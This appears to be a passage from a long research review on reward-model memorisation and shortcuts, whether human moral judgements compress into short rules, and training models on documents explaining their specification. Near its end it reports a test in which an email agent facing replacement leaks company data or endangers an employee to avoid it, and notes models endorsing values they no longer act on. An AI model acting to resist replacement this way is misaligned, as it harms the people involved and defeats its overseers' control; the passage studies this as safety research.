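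The reward models also memorised facts about how each dataset was made. For PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but they learned to recognise their styles and to score some higher than others. When people preferred another answer to one from a high-scoring language model, the reward models usually predicted the wrong winner unless they had trained on that pair. Style is still a useful cue, because people also rated some language models consistently higher than others, and the reward models' ranking closely matched theirs. It stops being useful when all the answers come from one new model.

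In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the responses, the reward models did much worse on held-out choices by people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or the topics they discussed. Almost all of these people were recruited in a second round, so the reward models may have memorised something specific to that round.

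On unseen pairs, the models relied heavily on length and complexity, and they also tended to score answers that complied with the request above refusals. Pairs where the person's choice went against these cues had high memorisation scores. A separate analysis, in which an algorithm found the features, gave a similar result for PRISM. The most memorised pairs were often ones where the person had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. For answers that took sides on controversial subjects, accuracy was moderate whether or not the models had trained on them. People may disagree on these subjects, in which case no single rule would predict all their choices.

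### A shortcut and its exceptions

These models do better than guessing on held-out pairs, so they are not just look-up tables. But they don't seem to have learned the rule that generated the labels, if there is one. They have learned a few shortcuts, such as "longer answers are better" or "compliance is better than refusal", and stored many of the labels that the shortcuts get wrong. This resembles the two-part code, with shortcuts in place of the generating rule.

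Even a weak shortcut can be worth learning when there are many labels. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work showing that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this imbalance into a strong link between length and score. A rule that is right 60% of the time saves only 0.029 bits per label, but over 100,000 labels it saves 2,900 bits, far more than it takes to state a rule about length. So a learner that favours short descriptions of the labels will use length unless it finds a better rule that makes length redundant.

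The exceptions a reward model has memorised help little with new cases. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, and the model has to compare "Yes." with a three-paragraph answer. It may have memorised several pairs in which a one-word answer won, but on a new pair it still tends to score the longer answer higher. This is probably not the useful memorisation that Feldman describes, because the models seem to have stored the verdicts without learning when a short answer is better.

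The evidence has several weaknesses. The models were small, though a less thorough repeat with 3 billion parameters gave closely matching results. Each pair was held out only five times, so its held-out average is imprecise. The researchers held out whole people, so a model might do better on a pair it had trained on partly because it had learned that person's tastes from their other choices. Verhoeven and colleagues think this effect is small, since the scores varied much more within each person's pairs than between people. They also point out that their results are associations. Showing that length causes a reward model's verdict would require changing the length and seeing whether the verdict changes.

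### Attempts to remove the shortcuts

RM-Bench, a widely used test of reward models, varies the style of answers separately from their correctness. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the styles match on the Normal split, and the incorrect answer has the richer style on the Hard split. A model that judged only by content would do equally well on all three. The 9-billion-parameter reward model that Wang and colleagues started from scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

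One approach is to penalise known shortcuts during training. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two answers are in a list of features such as length and tone. In simplified form, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂C

where K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they don't, and C measures how strongly the scores correlate with those features across a batch. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. When two answers have the same length and tone, the model needs a larger score gap to reach the same loss, so training pushes it to find some other difference between them.

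The method scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with known better answers, compared with 87.0% for the next-best method. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the runner-up. The gains are small, and some of the competing models had different training data. Ye and colleagues also report that the correlation of the scores with length, tone and flattery fell almost to zero. Yet the model scored 90.6% on RM-Bench's Easy setting and 46.9% on Hard, so style still had a large effect. A correlation across a whole benchmark can be near zero even if the model scores the richer style higher within most pairs.

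The method also requires someone to decide what counts as a shortcut. Its kernel includes ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which many labellers presumably value. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), methods that edit a finished reward model have a similar limitation, because they apply a fixed correction to a bias someone named beforehand.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the model for shortcuts during training. It uses simple rules to rewrite the preferred answer with the same content but plainer formatting, wording or tone, then measures how much the score gap between the two answers changes. If the gap changes from 2.0 to 1.6, the pair's weight in training falls from 1 to 0.6. If the preference reverses, the method adds an extra penalty. No weight falls below 0.1, so every pair still contributes to training.

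The timing of these tests strongly affects the results. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 38.5% on Hard, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. Recalculating the weights throughout training raised the score to 50.0%. A long preferred answer does no harm if something other than its length also leads the model to score it highly, and that can change during training. The rewriting rules are imperfect, though, and Liu and colleagues applied them only to preferred answers.

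Wang and colleagues also reweight training pairs, but they choose the weights by estimating how each pair affects the loss on RM-Bench. Their main version aims to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard.

| RM-Bench accuracy (%), ordinary training → with the method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 |
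| Liu and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

The Normal column best measures judgement, because style can't help or hurt there. Wang and colleagues' method produced the largest gain on Hard but slightly lowered accuracy on Normal. On chat questions, it brought Easy and Hard almost level, at 65.5% and 65.9%, but raised Normal by only about one point. The model had largely stopped using style without becoming much better at judging content. DynaCF improved Hard by less but also improved Normal, so the model may have learned more about content.

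Removing a shortcut can also remove useful information. After the reweighting, accuracy on harmless requests that a model should answer fell by 44.1 points on the Easy split. Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The longer response in these pairs was also the one that answered the question, which is a good reason to prefer it, but their method had given the pairs low weights or reversed their labels. Restoring the original weights recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

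Another remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a shortcut feature. In the three-feature example, a labeller could mark a short and a long harmless reply as equally good. Both replies get 0 on the privacy score, but their length scores differ by 2, so a single tie is strong evidence against the length score. Wang and colleagues cite a proof, for a simplified model, that training on ties reduces reliance on shortcuts without harming what the model learns from relevant features. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that most affect this reliance. However, someone still has to find or write these pairs.

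### Whether a better benchmark score means a better rule

A higher RewardBench score is some evidence of better judgement. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their accuracy on labelled cases about safety, moral norms and ethics. The rank correlation across all 24 was 0.80. Eleven of them were language models trained by direct preference optimisation. Among the other 13, which were dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant.

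RewardBench scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of gender bias (−0.09). On a different test, 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured sentences with gender stereotypes, and none significantly favoured the opposite. A model can therefore improve on a benchmark while keeping a shortcut that the benchmark doesn't test.

A low score can also be misleading, because the model may be able to make the distinction under a different prompt. One 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the morally acceptable action in only 39.4% of a set of contrasting pairs. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced the fixed question in the prompt with an explicit instruction, it got 99.6% right.

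Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the right answer. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and formatting dominated the results, and nine of the ten strongest features did not depend on particular words. A reward model's score on that part can therefore depend partly on how closely its length bias matches the benchmark's.

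Developers also need to know how a reward model affects the models trained against it. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark scores. Training against one kept improving the trained model's answers, while training against the other made them worse. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark accuracy and by how well they worked in use. The correlation between the two rankings was at most 0.37 for its own benchmark and at most 0.14 for the two alternatives it tested.

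### Reading preferences from a model's hidden states

A pretrained language model may represent something about human preferences before anyone trains it as a reward model. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* using a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. Kirin kept the network, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, frozen and trained only the probe on the preference labels. The labels came from an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies to the same conversation.

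The probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Always choosing the longer reply was right in 51.8%, and a rule based on length and the overall size of the hidden states did little better, so the probe used more than these simple cues. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%. These figures don't show how much the probe and the network still depended on length in less direct ways.

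Kirin's first version, in April 2026, had reported 95.2% for a more complex readout and 84.5% for a linear probe. The November version withdrew both figures after adding controls:

- The test had always put the preferred reply first, and the complex readout had learned to favour the first reply. It scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% in the reverse order. Averaging its scores over both orders gave 64.7%.
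- The linear probe's data contained two mirror-image copies of each pair, one with the replies swapped. Some pairs had one copy in training and the other in the test, so the probe could get the second right by remembering the first. Kirin now keeps both copies on the same side of the split.
- An interim version had cut long conversations off at the end, which is where the two replies differ. This made 649 of the 8,000 test pairs identical or left them so, and the scoring counted them all as errors. Keeping the end of each conversation corrected this, and raised the probe's accuracy.

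Kirin had also argued that the network stores preferences as comparisons between replies, not as a value for each reply. That would have been a problem for the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each reply its own score. But a linear probe with weights w can't distinguish the two, because w·(h₁ − h₂) equals w·h₁ − w·h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the replies' hidden states. A nonlinear network that took both replies as input together did 0.7 points better than one that scored them separately, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4, so the question remains open.

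The corrected result suggests that some information about human preferences is available in a simple form before preference training. But the result comes from one family of models and one dataset, and a probe can read information that the network itself doesn't use. The probe's 2,048 weights also don't explain why people preferred one reply to another.

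## Whether human judgements can be compressed into a short rule

Reward models trained on human preferences pick up a few shortcuts and store many exceptions. This may be a flaw in the models, but the labels may also follow no short rule. Philosophers have long argued about whether moral judgements follow one. Researchers have more recently begun to measure how much of a preference dataset a short list of principles can reproduce.

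### Reasons that change direction

Moral particularists, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that sound moral judgement depends on principles. Their central claim, the holism of reasons, is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count for nothing, or against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Particularists think moral reasons vary in the same way. A promise is usually a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if one promised to break one's next three promises. Being considerate is usually a reason to wipe someone's sweaty brow, but not if that person is a torturer.

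An absolute principle, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong", settles the verdict by itself. The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed weaker, contributory principles, under which breaking a promise always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Holism challenges even these weaker principles, because if it is true, the same consideration may count against one act and in favour of another, and its weight may vary too.

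Generalists, who defend principles, can respond by adding exceptions. For example, they can say that a promise counts in favour of an act unless the act is immoral or the promise was made under duress. Particularists object that the absence of duress only allows the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. That distinction matters for a theory of reasons, but for a learner that only has to predict verdicts, what matters is the length of the list of exceptions.

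The privacy rule from the three-feature example is holistic, because sharing a private fact counts against a reply only when there is no consent, but it still fits in one line. Generalists make the same point about morality as a whole, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They argue that the ways context changes a reason may follow a pattern that someone could write down. Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident".

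### Whether a shared pattern has to be short

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with how descriptive information changes moral verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of cases and then apply the words to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that nobody could do this unless the cases shared a pattern.

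Particularists accept that people learn from cases, but think they learn the range of ways a consideration can matter rather than a rule that covers them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". A fluent speaker knows the range of uses without having a core meaning that covers them all. Similarly, an experienced moral judge knows what kinds of difference cruelty can make, and looks to see which one it makes in each case.

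Even if there must be a pattern, it need not be short. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. If they are right, some true generalisation covers every case, because one could list all possible situations with their verdicts. But neither side counts such a look-up table as a principle.

A rule can be much shorter than a full table of verdicts and still be much longer than one line. Suppose that 20 yes/no features matter morally. They combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a table of verdicts takes about a million bits. If each feature has a fixed weight, the rule needs only 20 numbers, or 100 bits at 5 bits each. If every feature can also change the effect of every other, the rule needs another 190 numbers, one for each pair, and takes 1,050 bits. That rule is thoroughly holistic and too long for anyone to recite, but it is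 about a thousandth of the length of the table, and a learner might find it from a few thousand labels. The argument from learning is therefore evidence against the bare table, but it doesn't show that the pattern is short enough to state.

Philosophers disagree about whether a finite set of principles could capture moral judgement. Richard Holton suggests that some principle explains each moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a person who judges reliably in new situations must be relying on a finite number of considerations, with a finite number of conditions that enable or defeat them. Some critics answer that even a wise person may judge badly in utterly novel circumstances. If they are right, a model trained on such a person's verdicts could do well on familiar cases but be unprepared for the strangest ones, whatever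 labels it was trained on.

### Principles derived from ethicists' verdicts

A computer can search for a short rule that fits a set of human verdicts. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) did this with inductive logic programming, which builds explicit logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Its system, MedEthEx, handled a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the healthcare worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept the refusal.

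Each option received a score for how far it satisfied or violated three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Only 18 cases were possible under this scheme. Four verdicts were enough for the system to derive a principle that covered the other 14 cases.

The rule grows as cases are added in *GenEth*, a later system (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). One example is deciding when a car should take control from its driver. An ethicist scores both options on duties such as staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and the system uses the differences between the scores.

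| Verdict added | When one option is preferable to the other, according to the principle so far |
|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object: leave the driver in control | At most 1 point worse for autonomy |
| 2. The driver keeps drifting out of lane: take control | At most 1 point worse for both autonomy and lane-keeping, or at least 1 point better for lane-keeping |
| 3. The driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger: leave the driver in control | No change |
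| 4. A hay bale lies ahead, and the car behind is too close for sudden braking: take control | At most 1 point worse for both autonomy and lane-keeping and at most 3 worse for preventing harm, or at least 1 point better for lane-keeping, or at least 1 point better for preventing a collision |

After four cases, the principle has three clauses and gives the wrong answer in both of the example's remaining cases. In one of them, a person is standing in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. Taking control is 2 points better for preventing harm, 2 points worse for autonomy, and no different on the other duties. The first clause favours leaving the driver in charge, and no clause favours taking control. Anderson and Anderson treat verdicts on untested cases as provisional, and the system would add to the principle when it received these two. In a separate test, ethicists agreed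 with the system's verdicts on 123 of 140 questions.

GenEth can nearly always reach a consistent principle, whatever the verdicts, because any two cases differ in some way. When two cases have identical scores and opposite verdicts, it looks for a new feature or a finer scale that separates them, which is the generalists' strategy of adding exceptions. A consistent principle is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts had a short rule behind them. People had also done much of the work of finding the rule before the learning began, since the ethicists chose the features and Anderson and Anderson used only cases on which ethicists agree.

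### A network trained on killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without any principles. Guarini took up the suggestion in 2006 with networks that classified moral cases, and published results from a later version in 2013. In each case in the later version, Jack or Jill kills someone or allows someone to die, with a given motive and consequence. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

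The network reads a case one phrase at a time. Training worked far better when the network had to give a verdict after every phrase instead of only at the end, and some networks couldn't learn the task any other way. Judging after every phrase resembles the story of the broken promise, in which each new fact may change the verdict. It also gives the network much more information than one label per case, because it shows which phrase changed the verdict.

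Guarini then examined the 24 numbers the trained network used to represent each case. Permissible and impermissible cases lay at opposite ends of the main direction of variation, but the numbers also captured finer similarities that nobody had taught the network. Letting someone die to escape an imposed burden was labelled permissible, and killing for the same purpose was labelled impermissible. Guarini argues that one of the impermissible killings can nevertheless be seen as more similar to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. People who argue by analogy from one kind of case to the other rely on this kind of similarity.

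Guarini concludes that contributory principles describe the network better than thorough holism does. Under these principles, a consideration always counts in the same direction, but its weight depends on context. An earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, gives a central role to "surveyable" standards, which are limited in length and complexity.

The network has roughly 800 connection weights, far more than are needed to store 59 yes/no labels, so it isn't compact even if its description is surveyable. The cases also combine only 14 motives and consequences, and in such a small, tidy set each one may be more likely to always count in the same direction. Dancy's examples depend on unusual circumstances that the set would leave out, such as a torturer's sweat.

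### Inverse Constitutional AI

Ordinary preference labels are a harder test, because nobody has chosen the features in advance or removed the disputed cases. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the list of at most n written principles that best enables a language model to reproduce the labels. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model sees a labelled pair of answers and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
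2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The procedure keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs. For each pair, the principle votes for the first answer, votes for the second or doesn't apply.
5. The procedure drops principles that rarely apply or are wrong too often, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

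A language model then uses the list to judge new pairs. When Findeis and colleagues generated labels from three known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, the procedure often found principles close to the originals.

On real labels, it is hard to tell how much the principles contribute. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of general preferences, a model without principles did about as well as one with them, because its preferences already matched the annotators'. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them, so the principles did carry information. With about five times as much data, the figures were 34% and 61%. But an instruction to reverse the unaided model's choices would have matched about 73% of the labels in the smaller dataset and 66% in the larger one, so the procedure missed a shorter rule that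 matched more labels.

Findeis and colleagues also extracted three principles for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each list helped the model reproduce the choices of the user it came from but did not work well for the other user. The researchers tested the lists on the same choices they were extracted from, only 9 for one user and 12 for the other. Picking three principles from just 100 candidates takes about 17 bits, while 12 choices contain at most 12 bits, so a list can fit this few choices without compressing them.

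### Turning a list of principles into a decision

Clifford and colleagues tested the method on a larger scale, with six language models and three datasets. They selected up to 30 principles for each combination and applied them to held-out pairs, both by having a language model judge from the whole list and by majority vote. They also tried a refined version that discards weak principles early and has a language model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing the pairs they get wrong.

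| Held-out labels reproduced (%) | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original principles, language model decides | 64.9 | 60.5 | 68.2 | 64.5 |
| Original principles, majority vote | 61.3 | 57.2 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| Refined principles, language model decides | 68.0 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Refined principles, majority vote | 67.2 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 64.6 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the principles predict people's choices better than chance, but not by much. A rule that is right 65.5% of the time saves about 0.07 bits per label. If each of 30 principles took 100 bits to write down, using them would save space only with more than about 43,000 labels.

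A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict, which helps explain why the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs with the original principles. Suppose the list favours complete answers, polite answers and short answers, and one answer is complete while the other is polite and short. The second answer wins a majority vote, but the first wins if completeness takes priority. Ross's duties leave the same gap, since they specify what counts for and against an act but not how to weigh these considerations.

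A language model fills gaps in the list with its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues point out that some of the accuracy therefore comes from the model rather than the list. Results from Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model's contribution can be large. On their larger AlpacaEval sample, an unaided GPT-4o would have matched about 66% of the original labels, close to the 64.9% and 68.0% that Clifford and colleagues obtained with principles from other samples and several models.

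Refinement narrowed the gap between the majority vote and the language model, and their agreement rose to 78%. Many of the refined principles include exceptions, such as preferring concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity", so refinement also follows the generalists' strategy. It helped the majority vote more than the language model, presumably because the model could already supply many of these exceptions.

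The length of a decision rule also depends on how one writes it. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to represent a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints. A rule that follows the highest-ranked principle that applies needs only 59. A learner restricted to small trees will therefore tend towards ranked principles, even if people add up many weak considerations.

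The wording of a principle leaves room for interpretation. When two different models both thought an original principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. A single model asked twice agreed with itself 81% of the time, so only part of the disagreement is random. Different lists of principles can also fit the same labels about equally well. On PRISM, principles from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of held-out labels, and those from GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%. The DeepSeek list favoured answers that showed understanding of the user's concern, while the GPT-4o-mini list favoured answers that invited the user to say more or gave practical advice.

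Human judgements can be summarised with features instead of sentences. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a text's internal representation as a small number of active features. Measuring a feature doesn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. But someone still has to work out what each feature means, and the features need weights before they can be used to choose between two answers.

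### Disagreement among raters as a limit

No rule can predict every label if raters disagree. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the more popular answer in every pair. A perfect rule for predicting a random rater's choice would then be right 70% of the time, and two random raters would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. More generally, if two raters agree on a share A of pairs, the best rule that ignores who is rating has an accuracy between

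A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 70% agreement between raters, the limit lies between 70% and 82%. It is 70% when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and 82% when every pair is equally controversial.

By this formula, 65% would be the best possible result only if two raters agreed on between 55% and 65% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues don't report how often their datasets' raters agreed, so a much better rule may exist. Reward models give some indication of how hard such a rule would be to find. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on most of PRISM, and these reached 65% on held-out people after one pass through the data, slightly less than the written principles achieved with far fewer labels. The samples differed, and the models that applied the principles were much larger, but the two very different methods reached similar accuracy. This suggests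 that much of the remaining variation is noise, disagreement or something that neither method can easily learn.

Some of the difficulty in compressing human judgements into a short rule probably comes from differences between groups of raters. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of emphasising neutrality over providing information. Where it applied, it matched 58% of choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. A particularist might say that neutrality counts in favour of a response in some contexts and against it in others, though the two datasets also differ in their raters and questions. Within PRISM, Findeis and colleagues compared people born in two regions, using pairs that involved a model each group was known to like or dislike. One group's principles favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail, and neither list matched the other group's choices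 well.

A rule that takes the rater into account can exceed the limit. If 60% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 40% always prefer the longer one, the best single rule is right 60% of the time. Two short rules, plus a record of which one each rater follows, would be right every time. So a dataset can be almost incompressible for a learner that fits a single score, even when every rater follows a simple rule.

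### Several orderings instead of one

Mixing simple rules can also produce choices that no single score explains. Suppose one third of judges rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices best by giving all three options the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair.

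Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found patterns like this in language models' choices. They had seven open models compare 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, such inconsistencies were too large for any single ordering with independent random noise to explain. They remained when the researchers held the prompt's wording and the order of the options constant.

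Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings:

P(i chosen over j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is the share of choices that follow ordering k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the probability of choosing at random. On held-out pairs, the mixture usually predicted the models' choices at least as well as a single ordering, and much better on some tasks.

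They also applied it to human choices in the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment. About 59% of choices fitted an ordering that protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Another 26% fitted an ordering that protects doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women, and 15% fitted a third that is harder to describe. Gemma 4 31B, the larger of the two Gemma models tested, followed a single ordering that resembled the majority's. A reward model that fitted one score to the human choices would average the first two orderings, even though they conflict about whom to protect.

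Three orderings of 50 items still compress the judgements considerably. One ordering takes about 214 bits, so three take about 643, compared with 1,225 bits for a table with one verdict per pair. The phrase "protect the vulnerable" is far shorter than the ordering it roughly describes.

Several orderings don't always reflect several sets of values, however. It also took several orderings to explain four of the seven models' answers about city populations, which have only one correct ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as structured confusion about particular items. They also note that correlated errors could look like separate orderings, and that nobody has independently checked what the orderings represent. A minority ordering in human labels could likewise reflect either different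 values or a consistent mistake, like the skimming labeller's.

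## Giving the learner the reasons as well as the labels

Labels often don't show which of several values is behind them, or whether a pattern in them comes from a value or from a consistent mistake. A developer who knows the answer can tell the model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In that stage, the model trains on memos, blog posts, case studies and other documents about its own model specification, which cover both how it should behave and why. The model is then fine-tuned on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

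### Two models with the same taste in cheese

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might choose this way because they value affordable, accessible things or because they like American things. The choices could also reflect a taste in cheese with no wider value behind it.

The researchers wrote two specifications, one that explains the cheese preferences by affordability and one that explains them by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different specification, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. They tested the models on subjects that the cheese data didn't cover. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible options in areas such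 as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The cheese conversations also helped models apply the value to new subjects. Models trained on the documents and then on general instructions with no cheese preferences did this less than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations, even though the documents stated the value outright.

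### Told the value, or left to infer it

A small calculation shows how the two stages could work together. Suppose training works as if the model were weighing four hypotheses about the assistant it is learning to be. The starting percentages are invented.

| Hypothesis about the assistant | No documents: before cheese labels | No documents: after | Affordability documents: before cheese labels | Affordability documents: after |
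|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no particular tastes | 90% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Likes these cheeses and nothing more | 6% | 60% | 6% | 16% |
| Likes affordable things | 2% | 20% | 30% | 79% |
| Likes American things | 2% | 20% | 2% | 5% |

The labels rule out the hypothesis that the assistant has no particular tastes, which raises the probabilities of the other three hypotheses in proportion. The odds between affordability and America therefore don't change, and stay at 15 to 1 with the affordability documents. So the documents determine which value is more probable, while the labels raise the probability that the assistant has any such value. This would explain why the two stages together had more effect than the documents alone.

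On this account, the model was told the value and inferred that it applied to itself. Some evidence suggests that these are separate steps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. But the cheese result has a simpler possible explanation. The documents may have linked the cheeses to a trait, and the cheese conversations may then have strengthened that trait, much as a steering vector does, without the model doing anything like comparing hypotheses.

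Either way, the developer worked out most of the rule for the model. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the training documents have to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and it isn't enough for the two to appear together. The documents therefore supplied both the value and its connection to the labels, and the model only applied the value to art or fashion. That is real generalisation, but the models that recovered random attribute weights from choices alone are better evidence that a model can discover a rule.

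The cheese experiment shows that identical labels can lead to different values, depending on what a model has already learned. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs assumptions from outside the data, and the documents act as one of these. Every pretrained model already has some assumptions of this kind when training on labels begins, whether or not a developer chose them.

### Labels that contradict the documents

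If documents work like a prior, labels on which the two values disagree should be able to override them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter based on factors such as skill and how few voyages a crew has had that year, and never on cost. Another described dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives favour the same crew.

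On new assignments where the motives conflict, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose the profitable crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. This repeats the cheese result in a different setting.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model with the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents. The model with the profit documents chose the profitable crew 46% of the time.

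Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects of the documents are brittle, but the change also makes sense as inference. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives, so these 164 are the only labels that help a learner choose between them. For a learner given the charter documents, the profit rule fits every label, while the charter rule needs 164 exceptions. Recording which 2% of the 8,192 labels are exceptions takes about 1,160 bits. The charter rule with its exceptions would therefore remain the shorter description only if the documents made the rule itself at least that much shorter to state than the profit rule.

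A developer still has a problem if the 2% are mistakes. Documents that explain why private facts need consent might lead a model to the right rule at first, but a modest number of labels from the skimming labeller could then teach it her mistake.

Asking the model about its values might not reveal the change. In conversation, the model trained with the 164 conflicting assignments described and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one trained without them. The order was the opposite in the attribute-weight experiments, where a model acted on its preferences before it could report them.

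Documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment, the assignments illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% when the documents were unrelated. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller when the documents described the two clauses generally instead of giving worked examples. In a test with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

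### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a safety problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that it may soon be replaced. It can try to prevent this through harmful acts such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only conversations with one question and one answer, so the test was very different from the training.

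| Share of tests with harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 68% | 54% |
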